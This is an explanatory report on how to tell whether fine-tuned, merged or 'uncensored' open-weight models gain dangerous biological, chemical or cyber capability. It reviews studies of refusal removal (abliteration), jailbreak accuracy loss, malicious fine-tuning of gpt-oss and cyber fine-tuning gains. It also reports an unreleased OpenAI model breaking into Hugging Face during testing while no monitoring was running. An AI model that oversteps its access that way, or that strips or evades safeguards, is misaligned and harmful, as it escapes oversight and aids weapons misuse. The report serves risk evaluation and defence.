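# Detecting dangerous capability gains in fine-tuned and merged open-weight models

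## What is a derivative model, and what would it mean for one to become dangerous?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Companies, universities and hobbyists adapt these models and often publish the results. An adapted version is called a derivative, and the original is its base model. Most derivatives are made for harmless purposes, such as handling a language the base model handled badly, running on a laptop, or summarising legal filings. The safety concern is that a few might give real help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks without anyone noticing.

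Suppose three people at a small biotechnology company download an open-weight model and train it further on forty thousand biology papers. They find that it now answers questions from their laboratory better than before, and they upload it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Suppose the new version can also talk a beginner through work that used to need a virologist. Nobody has tested it for dangerous biological skill or had an obvious reason to. The team measured only how well it handled questions about their own assays. The base model's developer got no notice that the derivative exists. Hugging Face and the people who download the model have only its files and the team's description of it.

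### How people make derivatives

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and running the model does not change them. What the model has learned is spread across the weights, so a person cannot look up a skill in them the way they could look up a line in a computer program.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is much smaller than d and k. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent of the 16.8 million in W. People can share the correction,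 called an adapter, as a small separate file that is loaded on top of the base model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, with little or no new training. The simplest merge is a weighted average. Another common method subtracts the base model's weights from those of each derivative, then adds the resulting weight differences to the base model. Merging needs no training data and little computing power. The merged model may inherit traits from each parent.

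Refusal removal is any change that makes a model stop declining harmful requests. People do it through further training or by editing the weights directly, a method hobbyists call abliteration. It can also happen by accident, because fine-tuning on benign datasets can weaken a model's safeguards (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

Compression shrinks a model, either by storing each weight with fewer bits or by removing some weights. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. The model usually loses a little ability, but many more people can afford to run it.

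Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher may be much stronger, and it may be a closed model that outsiders can reach only through its developer's service. A student can therefore learn abilities that its base model never had, even if it shares no weights with the teacher.

Many derivatives go through several of these steps, carried out by different people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes supply chains with many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions. A derivative's lineage is the record of which models it came from. Uploaders don't always state it, so others sometimes have to infer it.

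### What counts as dangerous

A hazard threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer, an institute or a law requires extra precautions. A well-known example is the "High" level for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks. A model reaches High when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, such as a biology graduate, and "counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. The framework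 addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards against misuse in place before deploying it externally.

This wording has changed little since. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, repeats it as "Tier 2" and gives the example of information comparable to a conversation with a subject-matter expert, hard for a non-specialist to find, and good enough for accurate troubleshooting. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest model, gave a shorter version, "meaningful assistance" to novices in creating known severe threats, and OpenAI treated Astra as High. The wording may still change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules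 after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building and that a rewrite is under way. The reasons were Astra's cyber capability and a break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model during testing, neither of which involved biology.

The definition is imprecise. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Nobody can measure this directly, because no responsible laboratory will ask novices to make a pathogen and count how many succeed. OpenAI relies on indirect measures, mainly four tests of laboratory troubleshooting with pass marks based on how experts perform. Astra beat the pass mark on three, but two of those may now be too easy to be informative. OpenAI assigned High as a precaution and added that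 studies in real laboratories might change the conclusion. So even a company with a large safety staff has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a model has crossed the threshold, and nobody has gathered any evidence on the biotechnology team's upload.

Because OpenAI's threshold uses a 2021 baseline, a derivative can exceed it and still add nothing to what anyone could have downloaded the day before. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead measures the risk a model adds to the tools that a particular actor already has. In its account, each actor has some level of money, materials, skill and access, and AI can supply some of what is missing. A capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm.

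On that view, a model's test scores can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a 153-person laboratory trial of models from mid-2025, however, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the trial's result is already dated. In research from August 2026, scientists used AI models of genomes to generate thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 viable ones. Fine-tuned models contributed to that success, as did expert researchers, DNA synthesis and long laboratory screening. A derivative of this kind could therefore help a well-equipped laboratory a great deal while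 hardly helping a novice.

### Three changes that look alike

Suppose a stranger downloads the biotechnology team's model, asks for help with a failed virology experiment, and gets a correct, detailed answer. An earlier tester had got nothing useful out of the base model. The fine-tuning may have made the model more dangerous, but there are three ways this difference could have arisen.

One possibility is that the fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals. The base model could already have answered but refused to, so the change is in willingness. Willingness is usually measured by the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A second possibility is that the model learned from the forty thousand papers how to do something it could not do before. That is a gain in underlying capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries and is well equipped.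 A third is that the training made no difference here, and the stranger worked harder than the earlier tester, with a better prompt, a search tool, and fifty attempts instead of one. The base model would have done as well with the same help. The effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

OpenAI's results for Astra illustrate how much a model's unwillingness to answer can distort a measurement of its capability. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, or 38 correct. OpenAI then counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, which raised the score to 90%, or 54. The score doesn't show whether Astra could have answered those 16 additional questions correctly. The pass mark, an expert consensus baseline of 80%, or 48 questions, falls between the two scores. Astra is a closed model, but if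 an open-weight model had the same profile, someone could raise its score from well below the pass mark to above it by removing its refusals, without teaching it any new facts.

Detecting a change in willingness is fairly easy. A tester sends the derivative a set of harmful requests and counts how many it answers, and software can do most of the counting. But this test doesn't measure capability, so a derivative that has learned a great deal of virology will look safe if it still refuses, and one that answers every request badly will look alarming. How much the compliance rate matters depends on the base model. If the base model's capability was already above the hazard threshold, losing the refusals is enough to make the derivative dangerous. If it was below, the derivative cannot help much even if it never refuses, and it would need new capability or better elicitation to cross the threshold.

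To detect a gain in capability, the tester has to remove refusals from both the base model and the derivative, then give them the same difficult tasks and the same help. OpenAI does part of this for its Critical-level biology tests, where it reports results from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. This kind of testing requires expert-written questions with expert-checked answers, and it costs far more than counting refusals.

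Better elicitation doesn't change a model's weights, so inspecting its files, lineage or upload date won't reveal the gain. The only remedy is to retest old models when new tools appear. For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Astra report lists prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) as things that might bring out more. Tools can account for a large part of a result. In one Astra test, on how a virus and its bacterial host evolve together, the model had Python and several specialised biology models, so the score reflects the model and its tools combined.

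Fine-tuning makes the last two cases hard to tell apart, because it can teach a model something new or draw out an ability it already had. Casper and colleagues write of modifications that "elicit" harmful capabilities and others that "add" them. The difference doesn't affect whether a given derivative is dangerous today, but it matters for deciding where to look. The base model's developer could have found a dormant ability before release by doing similar training in-house, while an ability that came from someone else's data is much harder to anticipate.

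### Why nobody can take a model back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If OpenAI took down its own page for that model, the copies on other people's machines would still work, and their owners could still share them.

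A closed model runs on machines that its developer controls, so the developer can check who the customers are, filter requests, look for patterns of abuse, cut people off and add more controls over time. Constantin describes monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026, which samples every token (a short piece of text that the model processes), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and requires roughly 20% more computing. Even this much control does not guarantee safety. OpenAI was not running the monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what that model could do.

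Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off any filter that came with it. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer also cannot observe deployments or trace misuse to its source, and that a corrected version helps only if downstream users install it. They call release one-directional because a developer who opens a closed model cannot close it again. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should set their pre-release triggers lower than developers of closed models do, but add that nobody has yet worked out thresholds specific to open weights.

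Two factors may limit the risk from derivatives. The largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that Tse and colleagues think the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Compression and distillation lower that barrier, though the resulting models lose some ability. Openness also lets many more people look for problems, since any researcher with the hardware can examine a published derivative without permission.

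The harm from detecting a dangerous capability late depends on what can still be done about it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models accessed through a developer's service, because small-scale misuse would probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. With open weights, the early warning may still come, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If someone tests the biotechnology team's derivative before the upload, the team can keep it private. A week after the upload, Hugging Face can limit new downloads by removing the page, but a user may already have merged the model into another and published the result under a different name. After some months, the only remaining defences are outside the model, such as the screening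 of customers and DNA sequences by synthesis companies, which CSIS recommends.

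## Does removing a model's refusals change what it is able to do?

Hugging Face hosts many copies of open-weight models whose makers tried to remove the refusals without changing anything else. Uploaders often label them "uncensored" or "abliterated". One such copy, of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, has been downloaded more than 200,000 times. These copies usually comply with requests that the original models refuse. In 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark by asking 27 models for help with terrorism. Overall, 57% of responses were full refusals, but two builds without safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

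Those figures don't show whether the help is any good, or whether a copy is better or worse at chemistry than the model it came from.

One reason to expect little change in what a model can do is that training it on examples of compliance gives it no new facts about viruses or computer networks. Neither does weight editing, which finds the internal signal that triggers a refusal and suppresses it. But the edited weights also hold the model's knowledge, so a clumsy edit could damage that knowledge.

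### Multiplying knowledge by willingness

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that removes a model's refusals and tests it before and after. They work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Their main measure is a product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × compliance rate

The safety gap is this figure for the model without refusals minus the figure for the original.

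A hypothetical model answers 65% of knowledge questions correctly and complies with 10% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability, the product of these two rates, is 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065. If removing its refusals lowers accuracy to 63% and raises compliance to 95%, the product rises to about 0.60. This is roughly a ninefold increase, even though the model's underlying capability has fallen slightly.

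The two factors are measured on different sets of questions. Accuracy is measured on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The software also scores the model on whichever of A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability as the start of its reply, so even a model that was about to refuse gets a score. Compliance is measured on 1,111 open-ended harmful requests, with a language model judging whether each response complied.

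Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives their biology results for the Llama models before and after fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples. The products and gaps are calculated from their accuracy and compliance figures.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Product, before and after | Safety gap |
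|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |

Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, while compliance rose by at least 56. The gap roughly doubles between the smallest model and the largest, but only part of that increase comes from greater capability. The 405B model was more accurate than the 1B model (85% against 57%), but it also complied more often after the same kind of training (80% against 58%). The 70B model does not follow the trend because the original already complied with 18% of the requests.

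The Qwen results follow a similar pattern. After weight editing, the gap was about 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.41 at 7 billion and 0.65 at both 32 and 72 billion. Unusually, the smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the biology requests before any modification, and harmful fine-tuning lowered both its accuracy and its compliance, so its effective dangerous capability fell.

Fine-tuning can also remove most of a model's refusals unintentionally. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B Llama model on 50 safe examples from a dataset in which many of the answers are refusals. The model's compliance with the biology requests rose from 0% to 74%, while its accuracy went from 73% to 74%. A company could easily do this to its own model and see nothing unusual in the test scores.

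The product is useful for showing developers how little protection refusals give, but it is a flawed way to find dangerous derivatives. A model that refuses nothing and guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 0.25, far above most of the original Llama models. The product also equals the share of harmful requests answered correctly only if the model is as accurate on the requests it accepts as on the quiz. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is too high if models are less accurate on dangerous questions than on harmless ones.

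The most serious problem is that very different models can get the same score when accuracy is multiplied by compliance. A model with 80% accuracy and 50% compliance scores 0.40, and so does one with 50% accuracy and 80% compliance. If someone removes the remaining refusals, the first model's score rises to 0.80 and the second's to 0.50. Anyone who wants to know what an uncensored copy could do therefore needs separate figures for accuracy and compliance.

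### What newer models show

Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and some later models have much weaker refusals to remove. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI rated its cyber capabilities as level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyber exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. The unmodified model refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

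On tasks like SaferAI's, the safety gap for GLM-5.2 would be close to zero, because the model already complies fully and removing refusals can't raise compliance further. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. It can mean that the refusals are robust or, as with GLM-5.2 on these tasks, that there were none to remove.

Google's Gemma 4 12B is closer to the old pattern. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a 2026 comparison by Abliterlitics, an open-source project that examines uncensored models, tested the original model on 56 harmful requests about chemistry and biology. The original model complied with none of them, while several uncensored copies complied with more than 95%.

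Newer models do not reliably resist having their refusals removed either. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied several removal methods to older and newer releases of the same model families. After the most common kind of edit, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older release's to 37 points above it. Some of that resistance reflected how much effort Young had put into the editing. Young's best edit of Qwen3.8-27B still refused 14.0% of harmful prompts, while an edited copy that someone else had already published refused 1.4%, with average capability within a point of the original model's.

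### How much ability survives

The toolkit's accuracy figures come from a single kind of test. Other researchers have run a wider range of benchmarks, and most of their results also show small losses.

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested four abliteration tools on sixteen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, two of the tools changed scores by an average of -0.28 and -0.13 points. Those averages cover only three models, and the standard error of a single score was more than a point, so neither change can be distinguished from zero. The largest drop for any combination of tool and model was 18.81 points, about a quarter of the original score. Young found maths more sensitive than the other abilities tested, which included factual knowledge and common sense.

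In his later, larger study of 42 edited models, the average change on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Differences of one or two points are within the noise.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes a legitimate reason to remove a model's refusals: courts need to translate and summarise accounts of violent crime. After abliteration, scores for general knowledge (the MMLU exam, which covers 57 subjects), common sense and instruction following changed by a point or less. Translation quality fell by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But the model lost 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The widely downloaded Qwen3.5-27B edit changed in almost the same way, losing 0.66 points on MMLU and 6.87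 on TruthfulQA.

Abliterlitics compared twelve uncensored variants of one model, which makes it easier to separate the method's effect from the model's. Seven of the twelve stayed within 2.5 points of the original on both MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One of the seven had kept most of its refusals and complied with only 24% of harmful requests, but another complied with 86% and lost just 2.0 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.5 on GPQA. A model can therefore lose most of its refusals and keep nearly all of its measured ability.

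### When the edit does damage

The other five variants did worse, losing between 4.9 and 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro. The most compliant of the twelve, which answered 89.8% of harmful requests, lost 8.1 points on GPQA and 14.3 on TruthfulQA.

Gemma 4 12B reasons at length before answering, and several of these variants also sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The most compliant variant never finished its reasoning on 24% of GSM8K problems, compared with 7.6% for the original, and its score fell from 82.0% to 66.9%. Among the problems it finished, it got 88.0% right, compared with 88.7% for the original. The worst variant didn't finish 38% of its attempts, but its accuracy on the rest was 86.0%.

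Abliterlitics treats the score on finished problems as the model's real ability. That score overstates ability if the model tends to loop on harder problems, because those problems then drop out of the average. The lower score, which counts unfinished problems as failures, understates ability because a user can try again after a failed attempt. A fair test would allow several attempts per problem. Looping can't explain the loss on GPQA, where the model had no chance to reason before answering, so some of the damage to that variant was real.

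Pushing harder to remove refusals can greatly reduce a model's capabilities. As a control, Young tried a corrected and more forceful version of one edit on Gemma 4 31B. It cut refusals by a further 19.9 points, but the model's average capability score fell to 21.4 points below the original's, and its score on a standard coding test fell by 53 points. A model edited this way would be less useful for a cyberattack than the original, even though it refuses less often.

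FAR.AI had encountered a related problem when it fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to comply with harmful requests. Its researchers tried more than thirty versions of the attack. One version produced a model that refused only 1.7% of the time and got a harmfulness score above 93% from an automated judge. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the answers were much worse. The version they reported scored above 80% and still typically gave detailed responses, some with reasoning. Choosing the model with the highest harmfulness score would have meant choosing a less capable one.

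A model that no longer refuses may still give a vague or evasive answer that contains nothing harmful. In Young's later study, a second automated classifier labeled about a quarter of the non-refusals from edited models as harmless.

### The jailbreak tax

There is a separate line of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals without changing its weights. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, asked how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak works. They defined the tax as the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

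jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answers. A model that normally gets 80% right but gets 60% right when jailbroken has a tax of 25%, because it loses a quarter of its normal accuracy.

Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues used subjects with known answers instead. They made some Llama 3.1 models refuse all biology questions and others refuse all maths questions, then tried eight ways to get around the refusals. Methods that rewrote the prompt heavily could reduce maths accuracy by up to 92%. Removing the refusals by fine-tuning left accuracy largely intact on both the WMDP biology questions and the GSM8K maths questions.

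This is good evidence that a model keeps its knowledge while it is refusing, and that losses in ability come from the method used to get past the refusal. It is less conclusive about real safety training, because the researchers had only just added these refusals, using a fairly simple method, and a developer's own training may be more closely tied to the model's other abilities.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, testing 28 jailbreaks on newer Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, running with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7% on average and only about 2% under the strongest jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not retain more of their accuracy than smaller ones, so the improvement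 may be specific to newer or more capable systems.

Many of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, and much of the performance drop in weaker models came from failing to decode it. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks also caused larger drops. Users of an uncensored model can ask in plain words, so the drop from jailbreak prompts is a poor guide to the drop from removing refusals, and will often overestimate it. For the same reason, an evaluator who tests a base model with elaborate jailbreaks may underestimate what its uncensored copies can do.

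### From exam scores to dangerous skills

Most of the evidence so far comes from general benchmarks. A model's abilities don't all rise and fall together, so a small drop in its MMLU score doesn't reliably show that its dangerous skills survived.

One of the Gemma variants lost 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 16.9 points on a sarcasm-detection test. Another lost 6.2 points on MMLU-Pro but gained 1.9 points on the maths problems it finished. Scores on specialist tests can change by different amounts even within one profession. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an abliterated model's score hardly changed on a combat-medicine test but fell by 16.2% on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft. The paper suggests this happened because the prompts used to locate the refusal signal had little to do with either subject, which made the side effects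 hard to interpret.

The WMDP results are more relevant, since those questions at least concern hazardous subjects. Weight editing changed accuracy by no more than two points in any of the Llama and Qwen models that Dombrowski and colleagues edited successfully. But WMDP mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark depends on reasoning by comparing models' scores with and without thinking before answering. Thinking added 1 point on the WMDP biology questions, 7 on questions about laboratory protocols, 17 on planning DNA cloning and 25 on GPQA's hardest set. Across their models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA. They call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks. If refusal removal works in a similar way, WMDP would be one of the last benchmarks to show damage.

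Small losses can also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step of a twenty-step procedure right 98% of the time, it completes the whole procedure without error about 67% of the time. If editing lowers its accuracy to 97% per step, that falls to 54%, even though the same change would lower an exam score by only one point. Zhu and colleagues tested some of their jailbreaks on a task that required the model to act over many steps and found an average loss of 40%, though they describe the experiment as preliminary.

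Direct tests in dangerous fields are rare, and the answers are hard to grade. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant realistic mistakes, such as a wrong temperature or solvent, in good answers to questions about chemical weapons. Grading by technical keywords caught 10.5% of the mistakes, while comparing each part of the procedure with reference answers caught 50.9%. If removing refusals made a model get such details wrong slightly more often, even the better method would miss many of the errors.

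Some changes may affect how useful a model is to a novice without showing up as lost knowledge. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) gave original and abliterated models identical evidence about financial markets. The abliterated models bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often and used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, though none of the models could beat the market. The losses on TruthfulQA may be part of the same tendency. A beginner might follow an overconfident mistake in a laboratory protocol that an expert could catch.

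### What a tester can infer about an uncensored copy

The base model's measured capability is a good first estimate of what an uncensored copy can do. Most of the copies in these studies scored within a few points of the original, and those that differed by more were nearly always worse. One careful test of a base model can therefore replace tests of hundreds of copies, at least when the result is well above or well below a hazard threshold.

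For a model near the threshold, the relevant figure is the capability of the best available copy, even if other copies are damaged. People who want a capable model will switch to the one that works. In the Gemma comparison, the best copy was almost as capable as the original.

The estimate depends on how well the base model is tested. Refusals lower its score, and so do answers that omit content without saying so. In the court study, the original model softened or removed sensitive content in 12.3% of its summaries, and the abliterated copy did so in 3.7%. A tester who counted only outright refusals would have missed this and judged the original less capable than it was. Differences in set-up can also mislead. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* describes two such errors, compressing the models differently and using an outdated template for formatting prompts. Each produced a convincing but false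 difference between the original and the edited model.

A refusal test can't replace any of this, because it doesn't measure whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Ranking models by compliance can even reverse their order in scientific ability. Among the Gemma models, the original complied with 0% of chemical and biological requests and the most compliant variant with 98%, yet the original scored 8.1 points higher on graduate-level science. An overall compliance rate also doesn't reliably predict compliance in a particular field. One variant complied with 76% of the cybercrime requests but only 18% of those about chemistry and biology.

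All of this assumes the label is accurate. "Uncensored" describes how a model responds, but an uploader can use the word for a copy that was also trained for months on virology papers or merged with a specialist model. The base model's score then estimates only what the copy could do before that training or merge.

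## How much dangerous capability can further training or merging add?

Training on forty thousand biology papers might add a great deal to the biotechnology team's model or almost nothing. Developers already train large models on much of the public scientific literature, so the papers may mostly repeat what the base model learned before release. They would add more if the developer had deliberately left such material out of the base model's training data, or if the base model could recall the facts but applied them poorly.

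Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In this kind of worst-case fine-tuning test, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, evaluators train a model towards harm themselves to see how capable other people could make it. Tse and colleagues regard such a test as a necessary step before any open-weight release.

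### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI's researchers played the part of a hypothetical adversary that had machine-learning experts, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They used the company's best in-house methods for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

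The researchers first gave the model an extra round of training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, stayed about the same.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist questions, including some about finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts. The largest improvement came on long written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version passed the approximate expert score of 20%.

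That rise is weak evidence of what the model had learned. Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater ability, and they credit most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. Someone with an uncensored copy and a good search tool might therefore have got much of the benefit without specialist training. The model still fell short of experts on protocol mistakes, where refusals were not the obstacle, even after training aimed at that weakness.

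The comparison with other models was also reassuring at the time. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below the High threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the company's three other biology tests. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a leading open-weight model of the day, with browsing.

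Cyber training achieved less. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. Scores on harder, professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The researchers also tested models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

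Several things explain the small gain. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Web access hardly mattered, since the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general problem-solving habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on these general skills before release, and training on a few hundred more puzzles changed little. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points.

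An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from how success rose with the number of attempts, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. A well-funded group could afford that many when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

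Wallace and colleagues thought they might have underestimated how capable gpt-oss could become. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. The software around the model was simple, and they didn't try training it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which could probably have scored higher with fine-tuning, so the comparison if anything exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the risk. They warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually cross a hazard threshold.

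The experiment measured one model from mid-2025, and models have since improved a great deal. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and they outscored every expert on its question-and-answer tests. GPT-5.5 is closed, but open-weight models have advanced too, as the cyber results below show. A few points of improvement mattered little for gpt-oss, which started well below the threshold, but could matter for a newer model that starts just under it.

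### Cheaper gains in cybersecurity

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested a far smaller budget than OpenAI's. They allowed an attacker eight hours on one H100 data-centre chip, for less than $36, with no outside help and no stronger model to learn from. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters, which started with a 58% success rate on 36 high-school-level challenges. Its success rate rose by more than 40% in relative terms, from about 21 challenges solved to at least 29.

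Most of this gain came from elicitation. The best method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, without changing its weights. Simply repeating attempts also helped a lot. The baseline counted single attempts while the improved figure allowed many, so part of the gain comes from allowing more attempts. OpenAI's cyber scores already allowed twelve attempts per challenge, which helps explain why its researchers had less room to improve them.

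Wei and colleagues found a smaller gain from training the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other challenges. The model then did better on the test challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. Training for twice as long made its attempts too similar, so extra attempts helped less.

Cybersecurity suits this kind of self-improvement because a program can check whether an attack worked, so a model can attempt thousands of tasks and learn from its successes. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a similar approach that uses 486 successful runs by stronger open-weight models. Training on these runs raised the average scores of two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by 5.6 points each. The gains were 11 to 12 points on the easiest of three test sets, but only 2.6 to 5 points on the other two.

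Training a model for defensive work can also add cyber skill. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model built for security analysis. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks by 5.8 to 9.7 points over an earlier stage of the same project. Those benchmarks cover analysts' tasks, so they don't measure gains in offensive skill.

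### Larger gains in cybersecurity

By 2026 some teams were reporting much bigger improvements. In *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026), an independent team of seven fine-tuned three open-weight Qwen models and tested them on CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. *CyberFactory* (2026) reports a similar project with a much larger Qwen model. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the share of tasks the starting model failed.

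| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain as share of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 35B | 9.8% | 51.3% | 41.5 | 46% |
| Qwen3.5, 122B | 29.1% | 50.1% | 21.0 | 30% |
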